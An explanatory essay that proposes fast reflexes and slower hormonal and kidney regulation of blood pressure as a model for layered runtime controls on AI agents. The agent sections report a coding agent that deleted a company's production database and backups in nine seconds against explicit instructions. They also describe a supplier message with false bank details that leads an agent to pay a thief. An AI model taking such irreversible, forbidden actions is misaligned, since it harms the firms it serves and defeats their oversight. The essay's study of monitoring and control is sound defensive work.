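# Fast reflexes and slower backup regulators as a model for layered runtime controls on AI agents

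## What does controlling an AI agent at run time involve, and what is borrowed from the body?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. Organisations that use agents apply controls that work at very different speeds. Some are automatic and act before an action takes effect, or within moments of it. Others, such as human review, shutdown and retraining, follow minutes to months later. The human body steadies blood pressure in a superficially similar way. A nerve reflex responds within seconds, hormones act over minutes, and the kidneys act over hours and days.

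The comparison between the body and agent controls is an analogy drawn from cardiovascular physiology and research on AI agents, not a tested engineering method. We don't yet know whether designers of agent controls can learn anything from the body's arrangement.

### Agents and tool calls

Definitions of an agent vary, but most have a common core. In a 2026 notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the US standards agency NIST describes a generative model together with "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools, sometimes with little or no human oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that the model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. Two runs of the same task can therefore differ, so there is no single behaviour to inspect in advance.

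A tool call is a request by an agent to act on the world, such as by running a command, sending a message or making a payment. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, an application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its input values. The application runs the matching code and returns the result, and the model then either answers or makes another call. The model produces only text, and the application's software turns that text into an action, so a control can sit at that point.

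An AI purchasing agent at a mid-sized firm might be able to search, message suppliers and pay invoices. A manager asks it for forty office chairs at under €6,000. The model issues a search call, and the firm's software runs the search and returns a list. The model then issues four message calls in a single turn, asking four suppliers for quotes. (OpenAI advises developers to assume that a response may hold several calls.) The agent orders from the cheapest supplier, an invoice arrives, and the model issues a payment call with an amount and an account number. The payment reaches the bank only if the firm's software carries out that call, and the software can do so immediately or check something first.

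### Harm between two glances

The purchasing agent's three tools differ in how much harm a mistake can do. A bad search wastes a little time. Nobody can reliably take back a message once a supplier has read it, and a payment to the wrong account may be gone for good. Irreversible steps like these seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled just under a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classed 0.8 percent of them as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and a language model classified them from partial context.

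In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That seems fair for programming, where a person can test the result before releasing it, but it is less reassuring for a tool that pays invoices.

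Watching also fails when the damage happens faster than the watcher can respond. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all its backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. A supervisor who checked the screen every ten seconds could have missed it entirely. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*,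 he said that the hosting provider's interface let a single call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the agent's credentials had broad permissions.

Speed is only part of the difficulty, because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an external email, which together may leak confidential data. The purchasing agent faces a similar risk when a supplier's message contains a false change of bank details. Reading the message is harmless, and so is paying a genuine invoice, but if the agent pays the invoice using the false details, the money goes to a thief. To catch this, a control has to examine the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of the agent's steps on the task.

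A firm could require a person to approve every payment. Kaptein and colleagues count human approval among the useful controls, but they argue that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve requests without really checking them. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. It fits the purchasing case well because an approver who sees only the invoice can't tell where the account number came from.

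### Control while the agent is in use

Runtime control means any mechanism outside the model that watches, limits, corrects or stops an agent while it is in use. Training before release changes the model's tendencies, whereas runtime control changes what those tendencies can cause in a particular deployment. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which is a property of the model, from authority, which depends on how and where an organisation deploys the model. Even a perfectly aligned purchasing agent should have a spending limit, just as an honest employee does.

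*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, similarly separates safety methods in development from tools for control after deployment. Its ten principles for managing agents include runtime assurance and interruptibility.

The definition excludes instructions in the agent's prompt, even though they are not part of training. They make a forbidden call less likely, but if the model still produces one, they can't stop the software from carrying it out, as happened in the PocketOS deletion.

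*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots and other agents with bodies, lists the jobs of a runtime layer, and the list carries over to office software with little change. For the purchasing agent it would run roughly as follows:

- admit only certain tools, and evaluate each payment against the firm's policy;
- monitor the work as it proceeds, and interrupt it when something looks abnormal;
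- undo or repair what went wrong, where that is possible;
- bring in a person to approve or override;
- keep a log.

These jobs fall into two groups by speed. The fast layer consists of automatic controls that act before an action takes effect or moments afterward, such as a check that an account number matches the supplier's record. The slow layer's controls act minutes to months later, such as a clerk who reads yesterday's log and freezes the agent's payments. Retraining is a borderline case because it alters the model itself, but it belongs in the slow layer when it is done in response to something that happened in use.

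### Feedback, with a thermostat

"Control" has a more exact meaning in engineering, where it usually refers to managing a system's behaviour toward a desired outcome despite disturbances, often in a feedback loop (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). Negative feedback reduces a measured deviation by opposing it.

*Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020), a review of self-regulation in physiology, uses a room thermostat to show the parts of a self-regulating system. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the room's temperature. The thermostat compares the reading with the set point, the value the system works to restore, say 20°C. The heating or cooling, which engineers call the actuator, then acts to reduce the difference.

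Gain is the strength of the loop. Suppose a cold spell would pull the room down by 10 degrees if the heating stayed as it was. Suppose also that the heater responds in proportion to the error, adding G degrees of warmth for every degree below the set point. (Many household thermostats only switch the boiler on and off, but the proportional kind makes the arithmetic easy.) The room settles where cooling and extra heating balance. If e is the error that remains, then e = 10 − G × e, which rearranges to the general rule:

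**residual error = disturbance ÷ (1 + G)**

With a gain of 4 the room ends up 2 degrees too cold, and with a gain of 9 it ends up 1 degree too cold. With no feedback, the gain G is zero and the disturbance has its full effect. Stanford's lecture notes *Feedback control systems* give the example of a heated plate, which ends up 5 degrees too cold when its surroundings are 5 degrees colder than the designer assumed. Proportional feedback never removes the error entirely, because it adds extra heat only while some error remains. A controller that also accumulates the error over time can remove the rest, as a University of Exeter teaching page demonstrates with an oven.

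The formula does not include speed. Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control*, a course notebook, derives the same expression and notes that the time constant does not affect it. Two other quantities, latency and the time constant, describe speed. Latency is the delay between an event and the start of the response to it. If the thermometer hangs in the hallway, the heating may start five minutes after someone opens a living-room window. The time constant is how long a gradual correction takes to remove about 63 percent of the remaining error. With a time constant of 20 minutes, the heating completes about 86 percent of its correction in 40 minutes and 95 percent in an hour.

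Some controls act before an error occurs, which Billman calls feedforward. In Billman's example, a furnace starts as soon as a window opens, before the room has cooled. This requires a sensor on the window and information about how an open window affects the room's temperature. A check that examines a payment before the money moves also acts on advance information.

### The proposed comparison

Ideas about feedback have passed between machines and bodies before. Billman dates the link to 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow connected self-regulation in animals with engineers' negative-feedback systems. Physiologists applied the principle to blood pressure in the 1960s. The baroreflex senses stretch in large arteries and adjusts the heart and blood vessels, and IEEE's *Baroreflex* describes it as formally analogous to an engineer's closed-loop controller. The proposal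 applies the same scheme to an agent's runtime controls.

| Part | Blood pressure | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Stretch-sensitive nerve endings in the walls of large arteries | Software that reads each tool call, and the log of the trajectory |
| Comparison with a target | Nerve cells in the brainstem compare the signal with a set point | **The difficulty to be examined:** rules can permit or forbid a payment, but what is the measured quantity, and what is its set point? |
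| Actuator | The heart and the muscle of the blood vessels | Software that blocks or holds a call, or withdraws the payment tool |
| Speed of the first response | Within seconds | Before the payment takes effect, or within moments of it |
| Backup | Hormones over minutes, kidneys over hours and days | Monitoring, human review, shutdown, rollback and retraining, over minutes to months |

Several recent works come close to this comparison. *The CASE Framework* (2026) surveys attempts to apply feedback control to language-model agents and calls the transfer "recent and accelerating". In one line of work, each agent manages a feedback loop with an explicit controlled variable and set point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) bases its account of control on sensing, decision-making and intervention, which it takes from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. *The Agent Use of Agent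 Beings* (2026) also starts from cybernetics, and notes that an agent receives its feedback as text, such as a compiler error message, whereas a classical controller receives a number.

Biology appears in this literature too, though for other purposes. *Gubernaut* (2026) wraps an agent in a "homeostatic" controller to keep its output calm when a user provokes or flatters it. *R²AI* (2025) proposes a fast safety model backed by a slower, more deliberate one, which it likens to an immune system. The nearest precedent may be *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025), which draws on the body's hierarchy of reflexes, including the baroreflex, to argue that an autonomous machine need not have a single master brain. Layering by speed is also familiar in robotics, without reference to physiology. *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, recommends a design in which lower layers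 react quickly and higher ones plan further ahead. The comparison with blood pressure is more specific than any of these, but it has no experiments of its own to support it.

Software architects already use the terms "fast path" and "slow path", but these do not correspond to the fast and slow layers. In a 2026 article for O'Reilly, a technical publisher, Varun Raj uses "fast path" for routine steps that an agent takes within preauthorised limits, and "slow path" for the rare steps that have to wait for a check, for instance because they affect people outside the organisation. If the firm's software holds the chair payment for two seconds while it compares the account number with the supplier's record, the payment is on a slow path. The check still belongs to the fast layer, because it is automatic and finishes before the money moves.

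## How does the body correct blood pressure within seconds?

When a person stands up, gravity moves blood from the chest into the large veins of the legs. Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart pumps out less and the pressure in the arteries falls. Without a correction, the brain could run short of blood and the person could faint. The baroreflex begins to correct the pressure within about a heartbeat.

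Any comparison with agent controls depends on what this reflex measures, how long it takes to act, how much of a disturbance it removes, and what happens to an animal without it.

### Round the loop

The sensors are stretch-sensitive nerve endings in the carotid sinuses, where the artery on each side of the neck widens slightly, and in the aortic arch, the bend in the great artery just above the heart. Higher pressure stretches the artery wall, which makes the nerve endings fire more often. *Neurocardiology*, a 2024 review, describes two kinds of fibre that carry the signal. Fast-conducting fibres start to fire at about 60 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) and respond to each pulse and how steeply it rises. Slow-conducting fibres have a higher threshold, about 130 mmHg in rats, and follow the average pressure. The brain therefore receives information about both how high the pressure is and how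 fast it is changing.

The fibres lead to a cluster of cells in the brainstem, the nucleus tractus solitarius, and signals leave it by two routes. The vagus nerve slows the heart, while the sympathetic nerves make it beat faster and harder and tighten the blood vessels. When pressure rises, vagal activity increases, sympathetic activity decreases, and the vessels relax, according to the 2021 review *Angiotensin II and the Cardiac Parasympathetic Nervous System in Hypertension*. In the sympathetic route, more stretch therefore has to produce less nerve activity. *Closed-Loop Identification of Baroreflex Properties in the Frequency Domain* (Kawada, Saku and Miyamoto, 2021) attributes this inversion, which makes the feedback negative, to cells in the lower brainstem that inhibit the cells driving the sympathetic nerves.

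When someone stands up, the sequence runs as follows:

1. Pressure falls, the artery walls stretch less, and the sensors fire less often.
2. The brainstem reduces the vagal signal, and the heart speeds up.
3. The brainstem increases the sympathetic signal. The heart speeds up further and beats harder, and the vessels tighten.
4. Pressure rises again, and so does the firing of the sensors, which weakens the correction.

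Step 2 can be quick partly because the vagus is already slowing the heart before the person stands, and much of the first response to standing consists of reducing that slowing. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest. With no nerves acting on it, this person's heart would beat about 100 times a minute. The sympathetic nerves raise that rate slightly and the vagus lowers it much more, which leaves a resting rate of 71.

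### Which part is faster than a second?

Quigley and colleagues put the minimum latency of the heart-rate reflex at about 0.25 seconds, with a peak at about 2.5 seconds. The sympathetic response is much slower, taking 2 to 3 seconds to begin and 5 to 10 seconds to reach its maximum (Convertino, 2014, *Neurohumoral mechanisms associated with orthostasis*). Descriptions of the baroreflex as acting in under a second therefore fit only the start of the vagal effect on the heart, not the tightening of the vessels.

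Distance and conduction speed account for part of the difference. *Valsalva maneuver*, a study of a breathing test of these nerves, puts conduction speed at about 7 metres per second in the vagal fibres to the heart and about 1 metre per second in the sympathetic fibres to muscle. The vagal path is also shorter. At 1 metre per second, a signal takes well over a second to travel from the brainstem to the lower leg, and *New indices from microneurography to investigate the arterial baroreflex* cites a delay of about 2 seconds between firing in the carotid sinus nerve and sympathetic activity in the leg. The delay is longer in taller people.

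The muscle in the vessel walls then has to contract. Researchers can time the process by applying suction or pressure to the neck, which changes the stretch of the carotid sinus from outside. In a 2023 experiment, *Experimental carotid baroreceptor stimulation reduces blood flow velocities*, neck suction lowered heart rate and blood pressure from the first second, and both were still lower at the tenth. *Arterial baroreflex control of muscle sympathetic nerve activity under orthostatic stress* cites a normal peak in the pressure response 6 to 8 seconds after a five-second neck stimulus begins, and attributes it mainly to the vessels, with little contribution from the heart's output.

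Convertino's experiments give mixed evidence on whether the sub-second part of the reflex matters when the slower part produces most of the correction. Eleven healthy men lay with their lower bodies in a chamber while a pump lowered the pressure inside it in stages, which draws blood towards the legs much as standing does. The researchers recorded how far each man could go before he was about to faint. A drug that blocks the vagus did not change this limit, but one that blocks the sympathetic effect on the heart cut it by 49 percent in the men with high tolerance and by 39 percent in the others.

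The suction in those tests increased in stages, which gave the sympathetic nerves time to take over, so the results alone make the vagal response look dispensable. Convertino argues that the vagus matters in the first seconds of a sudden change. When the chamber pressure fell rapidly, the sensitivity of the vagal reflex was the only reflex measure that helped predict when a person would come close to fainting. This is an association, and Convertino says that blocking each nerve in turn and watching the first ten seconds would settle the matter. Still, it seems right that a test in which the load builds slowly can miss the value of a fast response.

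### How much of a disturbance does the reflex remove?

As with the thermostat, the reflex shrinks a steady disturbance to 1/(1 + G) of its size, where G is the gain. Physiologists call G the open-loop gain because measuring it directly requires breaking the loop. In animals, surgeons can isolate a carotid sinus from the rest of the circulation and set the pressure inside it with a pump. If a rise of 10 mmHg in the sinus lowers the pressure in the rest of the body by 20 mmHg, the gain is 2.

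Another way to measure the gain is to compare how far the same disturbance moves the pressure with and without the reflex. McRitchie, Vatner and colleagues, in *The role of arterial baroreceptors in the regulation of arterial pressure*, raised and lowered the pressure of conscious dogs with drugs and by bleeding, in intact animals and after cutting the nerves from the sensors. If a disturbance moves the pressure by 30 mmHg without the reflex and by 10 mmHg with it, the ratio, 1 + G, is 3, so the gain is again 2. Published estimates in animals range from 1.0 to 3.5.

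Researchers can't do such surgery on healthy volunteers. In an intact person, pressure changes nerve activity while nerve activity changes pressure, so a simple recording of both can't separate the two effects. *Systems physiology of the baroreflex during orthostatic stress* (Kamiya, Kawada and Sugimachi, 2014) identifies this problem as the main obstacle to human measurements.

Yamasaki, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic and Integrative Framework for Understanding Human Sympathetic Arterial Baroreflex Function*, measured the two halves of the baroreflex loop separately. Seven healthy men aged 19 to 37 lay on a bed that tilted in five-minute steps from slightly head-down to 60 degrees head-up. At each step the researchers measured blood pressure at collarbone height, close to the sensors, and took blood to measure norepinephrine, a chemical that sympathetic nerves release, as a stand-in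 for nerve activity. On average, norepinephrine rose by 8.92 picograms per millilitre for every 1 mmHg that the pressure fell.

To measure the return half of the loop, from nerves to pressure, the researchers gave a drug that shuts off the sympathetic signal and watched norepinephrine and pressure fall together. With the men lying flat, pressure fell 0.61 mmHg for each picogram per millilitre drop in norepinephrine. Multiplying this slope by the one from pressure to nerves gives the gain, which has no units. The average slopes multiply to about 5.4, while the published estimate of 5.62 is the mean of the seven men's individual results. With the bed tilted head-up by 15 degrees, the return slope dropped to 0.36 and the gain to 3.75.

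Suppose something would lower the pressure by 20 mmHg without the reflex. With the reflex, the remaining drop is 20 ÷ 6.62, or about 3.0 mmHg, when lying flat and 20 ÷ 4.75, or about 4.2 mmHg, when tilted.

| Estimate | Gain | What remains of a 20 mmHg disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, lowest | 1.0 | 10.0 mmHg |
| Animals, highest | 3.5 | 4.4 mmHg |
| People tilted by 15 degrees | 3.75 | 4.2 mmHg |
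| People lying flat | 5.62 | 3.0 mmHg |

Increasing the gain has diminishing returns. Raising it from 0 (no reflex) to 1 removes 10 mmHg of the error, whereas raising it from 3.75 to 5.62 removes only 1.2 mmHg.

Yamasaki and colleagues suggest that tilting lowers the gain because less blood reaches the heart, so the same nerve activity raises blood pressure by less. The tilt therefore both lowers the pressure and weakens the correction. In their averaged diagram, a 15-degree tilt lowers the pressure by 6 mmHg with the reflex and would lower it by 24 mmHg without it. If the tilt had not changed the gain, the fall with the reflex would have been under 4 mmHg.

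These human figures have limits. The researchers blocked the vagus with atropine throughout, so the gain reflects only the sympathetic route and not the vagal route, which acts in under a second. They took each reading at the end of five minutes, so the 3.0 mmHg is a settled value rather than one the body reaches in the first seconds. Norepinephrine in the blood depends on how fast the body clears it as well as how much the nerves release. The sample was also small, with only seven young men, as Yamasaki and colleagues acknowledge.

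The effect also looks smaller in the raw pressures than in the calculated gain. With the sympathetic signal shut off, the 15-degree tilt lowered the average pressure by 15 mmHg, from 61 to 46. With the signal intact, the tilt lowered it by 8 mmHg, from 87 to 79. Taken at face value, the signal cut the drop by about half, which would put the gain near 1. The comparison isn't clean, because the drug had already brought the pressure far down before the tilt began. Still, it is a reason to treat the 3.0 mmHg as an illustration of the arithmetic rather than a settled fact about people.

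The strength of the response also depends on how fast the disturbance arrives. Kamiya and colleagues tilted 12 healthy people to 30 degrees over 30 seconds, 5 minutes or 30 minutes, and the fastest tilt produced the largest rise in sympathetic activity. Experiments on rabbits suggest this is because the part of the loop that runs through the brainstem responds more strongly to rapid changes than to slow ones. The heart and vessels partly offset this by responding more weakly to rapid changes in nerve activity. This can't be the whole explanation in people, because sympathetic activity stayed above its final level for about three minutes after the fastest tilt, while a simulation with the rabbit values gave less than 20 seconds.

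### What happens without the reflex?

If surgeons cut the nerves from the sensors, the animal loses the baroreflex but keeps its other means of controlling pressure. *Role of the Baroreceptor Reflex in Daily Control of Arterial Blood Pressure and Other Variables in Dogs* (Cowley, Liard and Guyton, 1973) compared continuous pressure recordings from dogs with and without these nerves. Mean pressure was about 11 percent higher in the denervated dogs (112.7 mmHg, compared with 101.6 mmHg in the normal dogs). The standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings scatter around the mean, was twice as large in the denervated dogs. One could test an agent's controls in a similar way, by switching off one layer and observing the rest.

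Norman and colleagues (1981) found an even clearer contrast in rats. They recorded nine denervated and eight normal rats continuously for 24 hours, a month after the operation. Both groups had a mean pressure of 119 mmHg, but the standard deviation was 8 mmHg in the normal rats and 19 mmHg in the denervated ones. If the readings followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would fall between 111 and 127 mmHg in a normal rat and between 100 and 138 mmHg in a denervated one.

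When Norman and colleagues measured pressure in the same rats the usual way, with each animal held in a plastic restrainer, the denervated rats averaged 145 mmHg and the normal rats 119. The restraint disturbed the animals' blood pressure, and the denervated rats had no reflex to limit the effect. A researcher with only these few readings could easily have mistaken this response to stress for chronic high blood pressure.

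A month might be too short for mean pressure to drift, or the surgery might leave some of the nerves intact. To address both concerns, Radaelli, Mancia and colleagues (2019), in *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats*, followed 10 denervated rats for seven months and checked for a working reflex at the end. They detected none. Mean pressure was 87 mmHg in the denervated rats and 95 mmHg in 33 normal rats, but the difference was not statistically significant. The variance of pressure was 64 mmHg² in the denervated rats and 12 mmHg² in the normal ones. Most of the increase came from swings lasting 20 to 100 seconds, which had more than twelve times the normal power.

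Together the experiments support the conclusion that the reflex limits swings in pressure much more than it sets the average level. The dogs are a partial exception, since 11 mmHg is not negligible. Experiments of this kind are also hard to interpret because the animal adapts. Radaelli and colleagues' rats had a raised mean pressure of 103 mmHg three days after the operation, and it came down later. Radaelli and colleagues suggest that the brain centres that had lost their input may have adjusted, or that other mechanisms took over. Normal pressure after seven months shows that the body can manage the average level without the reflex, but it is weaker evidence that an intact reflex contributes nothing to that level.

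### How delay produces a rhythm

Normal rats showed a distinct rhythm in blood pressure at 0.38 cycles per second, or one wave every 2.6 seconds. In the denervated rats, this rhythm was less prominent and its peak in the frequency spectrum disappeared. People have a slower version, with about one wave every 10 seconds. Physiologists call these slow oscillations Mayer waves, and a common explanation is that the reflex produces them because it responds after a delay.

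When the pressure dips, the sympathetic signal increases, but the vessels take several seconds to tighten fully. By then the pressure may have recovered for other reasons, and the late tightening pushes it too high. The sensors then fire more, the sympathetic signal weakens, and the vessels relax, again several seconds late, so the pressure falls too low. A correction is most disruptive when it arrives half a cycle late, because it then pushes the pressure in the direction it is already moving. In a 10-second wave, that delay is 5 seconds. The sympathetic response peaks after 5 to 10 seconds, so it is slow enough to cause this, but the vagal response is probably too quick.

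*Seven Mathematical Models of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Curcio, D'Orsi and De Gaetano, 2021) describes a model by DeBoer and colleagues that calculates each heartbeat from the ones before it. In that model, a delay in the baroreflex loop was enough to produce the 10-second wave.

Whether a pressure wave dies away or keeps itself going depends on the loop's gain. Kamiya and colleagues' model of the loop, based on rabbits, has a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds between the sensors and the sympathetic nerves and another of 1 second between the nerves and the pressure, on top of the gradual response of the heart and vessels. With these values, the total lag reaches half a cycle for waves about 5 seconds long, and the loop has only about a fifth of the gain for those waves that it has for steady disturbances. If the steady gain is 1, as Kamiya and colleagues assumed, a wave returns at a fifth of its size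 and soon dies away. If the steady gain were 5, the wave would return at full size and keep itself going.

A loop starts to amplify some disturbances well before that point. With these rabbit delays and a steady gain of 4, it would cut a constant disturbance to a fifth of its size but make one that repeated every 5 seconds about five times as large. More gain therefore reduces the error only for disturbances that are slow compared with the delay. This trade-off holds for any feedback loop that acts late, but human delays differ from the rabbit ones, so combining the rabbit delays with the human gain of 5.62 would not show that people are on the edge of instability.

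The disappearance of the peak in denervated rats fits this explanation well, but it doesn't show that the reflex is the only source of such waves. When Radaelli and colleagues startled denervated rats with a jet of air, the power of the swings in the same frequency range rose from 1.2 to 3.1 mmHg², even though these rats lacked the reflex. The brain can probably generate some of this rhythm by itself.

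### Why the reflex doesn't hold one level for long

Resetting may help explain why the average pressure changes so little when the reflex is gone. If the pressure stays at a new level, the baroreflex shifts toward keeping it there. It is as if a thermostat's setting gradually moved from 20°C toward 24°C because the room had been at 24°C all afternoon.

*A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* (Beard, Pettersen and colleagues, 2013) models an experiment on dogs that shows the shift directly. Coleridge and colleagues raised and lowered the pressure in the aorta and recorded how often the sensors fired. In one condition the pressure started from its normal mean of about 100 mmHg, and in the other the mean had first been held at 125 mmHg for 20 minutes. Holding the pressure at the higher level moved the whole curve of firing against pressure to the right, so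 the sensors needed a higher pressure to fire at the same rate. The brainstem then received a signal closer to the normal one, although the pressure was still raised.

In Beard and colleagues' model, this happens because the sensors respond to the difference between the present stretch of the artery wall and its recent average. The average approaches the present stretch with a time constant of about 250 seconds, so it closes about 99 percent of the gap in 20 minutes. The sensors also become less responsive after heavy firing. Both effects help the model match another experiment, in which a sudden rise in pressure from 40 to 93 mmHg made the sensors fire rapidly at first and then less and less over several minutes.

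How completely the reflex resets depends on the experiment. In *Pulsatile sinus pressure changes evoke sustained baroreflex responses in awake dogs*, researchers raised the pressure in an isolated carotid sinus and held it steady. The dogs' blood pressure fell by about 33 mmHg, then returned to its starting level within five minutes. When the raised pressure pulsed, as it does in a living artery, the response lasted. In anaesthetised dogs, 20 minutes at a new sinus pressure moved the reflex's set point by only about a quarter of the change, on average. The reflex does reset over minutes, then, but probably only partly in normal life.

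Over longer periods, the reflex seems to adjust further to a raised pressure. McCubbin recorded from the carotid sinus nerves of dogs with long-standing high blood pressure caused by kidney damage. The reflex still worked, but around the raised pressure, so it helped maintain the high pressure instead of opposing it. Such a reflex would probably resist a treatment that suddenly lowered the pressure, as it would any other fall.

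The 1/(1 + G) rule therefore applies best to disturbances that last from several seconds to a few minutes. Over hours or days, the reflex's reference pressure also shifts. Many physiologists have concluded that a reflex that resets in this way can't determine long-run blood pressure, and they assign that role to the kidneys. Beard and colleagues argue from their model that resetting doesn't rule out the reflex for that role.

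## What do hormones and the kidneys add to the fast reflex?

The baroreflex can speed up the heart and tighten the blood vessels, but it can't replace lost fluid or remove excess fluid. After a heavy bleed, it may keep the pressure close to normal for a while, even though much of the blood is missing. Hormones and the kidneys act more slowly to restore the volume.

According to *Blood pressure control* (Guyton, 1991), nerves respond first, then hormones, then the kidneys. *Kidneys and Fluids in Pressure Regulation* (Guyton, 1992) says that hormones act over minutes to hours, as does the movement of fluid between the blood and the surrounding tissues.

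### How the hormones raise pressure

The main hormonal route is the renin–angiotensin system, which begins in the kidney. When pressure falls, it works as follows:

1. Cells in the walls of the kidney's small arteries release renin, an enzyme, into the blood.
2. Renin cuts a protein from the liver to make angiotensin I, which has little effect of its own.
3. Another enzyme, abundant in the lungs, converts angiotensin I to angiotensin II.
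4. Angiotensin II tightens blood vessels throughout the body and makes the kidneys retain more salt and water.
5. It also causes the adrenal glands, just above the kidneys, to release aldosterone. This hormone makes the kidneys retain still more sodium, and water follows the sodium.

Beard and colleagues estimated from animal data that renin approaches a new level with a time constant of about 13 minutes and angiotensin II follows with a time constant of about 1 minute. At those rates, the system needs roughly 40 minutes to complete 95 percent of its response. Aldosterone takes longer, usually an hour or more, because it works largely by changing which proteins the kidney cells make.

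The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases vasopressin (antidiuretic hormone) when the blood becomes too concentrated or when blood volume or pressure falls considerably. Within minutes, vasopressin makes the kidneys return more water to the blood, and at high levels it also narrows blood vessels. According to *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure* (Zanutto, Valentinuzzi and Segura, 2010), signals from sensors in the heart, lungs and arteries influence the release of both vasopressin and renin.

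An experiment on rabbits shows how nerves and hormones respond together to blood loss. The researchers withdrew 2 percent of the rabbits' blood volume each minute, and Beard and colleagues simulated 17.5 minutes of this, a loss of 35 percent. In the simulation, mean pressure fell only from 100 to about 93 mmHg. Sympathetic tone, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.81, and renin rose from 0.19 to 0.67 on a similar scale. The simulated pressure and heart rate were close to the measured ones, but renin matched less well. It rose gradually in the model, whereas in the rabbits it rose almost in a step after they had lost about 20 percent of their blood.

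One of the kidney's own sensors seems to have a threshold. *The renal baroreflex* (Van Ochten, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 30 animal studies in which researchers changed only the pressure in the kidney. Renin release increased steadily as this pressure fell below about 93 mmHg and was flat above that. The animals' normal kidney pressure averaged about 109 mmHg, so it could fall by some 16 mmHg before this sensor had much effect. The threshold is approximate because most of the studies had a high risk of bias.

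Low pressure in the kidney is one of four triggers for renin release that van Ochten and colleagues list. Release also rises when the sympathetic nerves are more active, when less salt passes a sensor in the kidney's tubules, and when the hormones that normally restrain it decline.

### Pressure natriuresis and "infinite gain"

The kidneys also respond to pressure directly. When arterial pressure rises, they excrete more sodium and water, a response called pressure natriuresis. Blood volume then falls, so less blood returns to the heart, the heart pumps out less, and pressure comes down. When pressure is too low, the kidneys excrete less than the person takes in, and blood volume builds up again.

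In Beard and colleagues' model, which uses data from dogs, each extra 1 mmHg of blood pressure adds 0.125 millilitres a minute to urine flow, which is normally 0.58 millilitres a minute. If the pressure stayed 1 mmHg too high all day, the dog would lose an extra 180 millilitres, compared with about 1.4 litres of circulating blood. The correction therefore accumulates for as long as the error lasts, as in the oven controller that adds up its error over time. The baroreflex's response, by contrast, shrinks as the error shrinks.

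This is the basis of Guyton's best-known claim. *Arterial pressure regulation* (Guyton, Coleman and Cowley, 1972) describes many mechanisms with weak or moderate gain and one, the kidney's, with infinite gain "when sufficient time is allowed". The residual error is disturbance ÷ (1 + G), where G is the gain, so infinite gain leaves no error. Infinite gain here means that the kidneys keep acting until the error is gone, not that they act with unlimited force or speed.

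The volumes of fluid involved can be small. Guyton explained in 1992 that the faster controls have often made most of the correction already, and that a little extra fluid raises pressure by a surprising amount. The extra fluid first increases blood flow, and the tissues respond to the surplus flow by tightening their vessels, which raises the pressure further.

The error that disappears is the distance from a particular pressure, the one at which the kidneys excrete as much as the person takes in. In the dog model this balance is simple to calculate. Urine production stops at 95.3 mmHg and rises by 0.125 millilitres a minute for each mmHg above that, so an intake of 0.58 millilitres a minute requires 0.58 ÷ 0.125, or about 4.7 mmHg more:

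**balance pressure = 95.3 + 4.7 = 100 mmHg**

The kidneys eventually return the pressure to 100 mmHg unless a disturbance changes the intake or the kidney's response to pressure. A change in either one changes the balance pressure, which is the pressure the kidneys restore. For instance, five times the intake with the same kidney response would raise the balance pressure by about 19 mmHg.

Healthy dogs show a much smaller rise, because their hormones adjust the kidney's response. *Chronic Blood Pressure Control* (2012) describes an experiment in which dogs received between about 5 and 500 milliequivalents of sodium a day. Normally angiotensin II falls as salt intake rises, which lets the kidneys excrete the extra salt at almost the same pressure. When researchers infused angiotensin II at a constant rate to keep its level from falling, the dogs' pressure became sensitive to salt. Beard and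 colleagues estimated from such data that the pressure at which urine production stops is about 75 mmHg without angiotensin II and about 125 mmHg with a saturating dose.

Guyton drew a strong conclusion from infinite gain. *The surprising kidney-fluid mechanism for pressure control* (Guyton, 1990) recalls the moment in 1966 when the group first recognised the principle, and argues that every other control must alter the kidney-fluid mechanism if it is to change pressure for long. Two experiments in *Chronic Blood Pressure Control* support this for angiotensin II:

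- Researchers infused the hormone into animals while an inflatable cuff on the kidney's artery kept the pressure there normal. The kidneys went on retaining sodium until the researchers released the cuff and the kidneys received the raised pressure.
- Other researchers transplanted kidneys between normal mice and mice without the main angiotensin receptor. Angiotensin II raised the pressure of mice that had the receptor only in their kidneys as much as that of normal mice. Mice with the receptor everywhere except in their kidneys did not develop high blood pressure.

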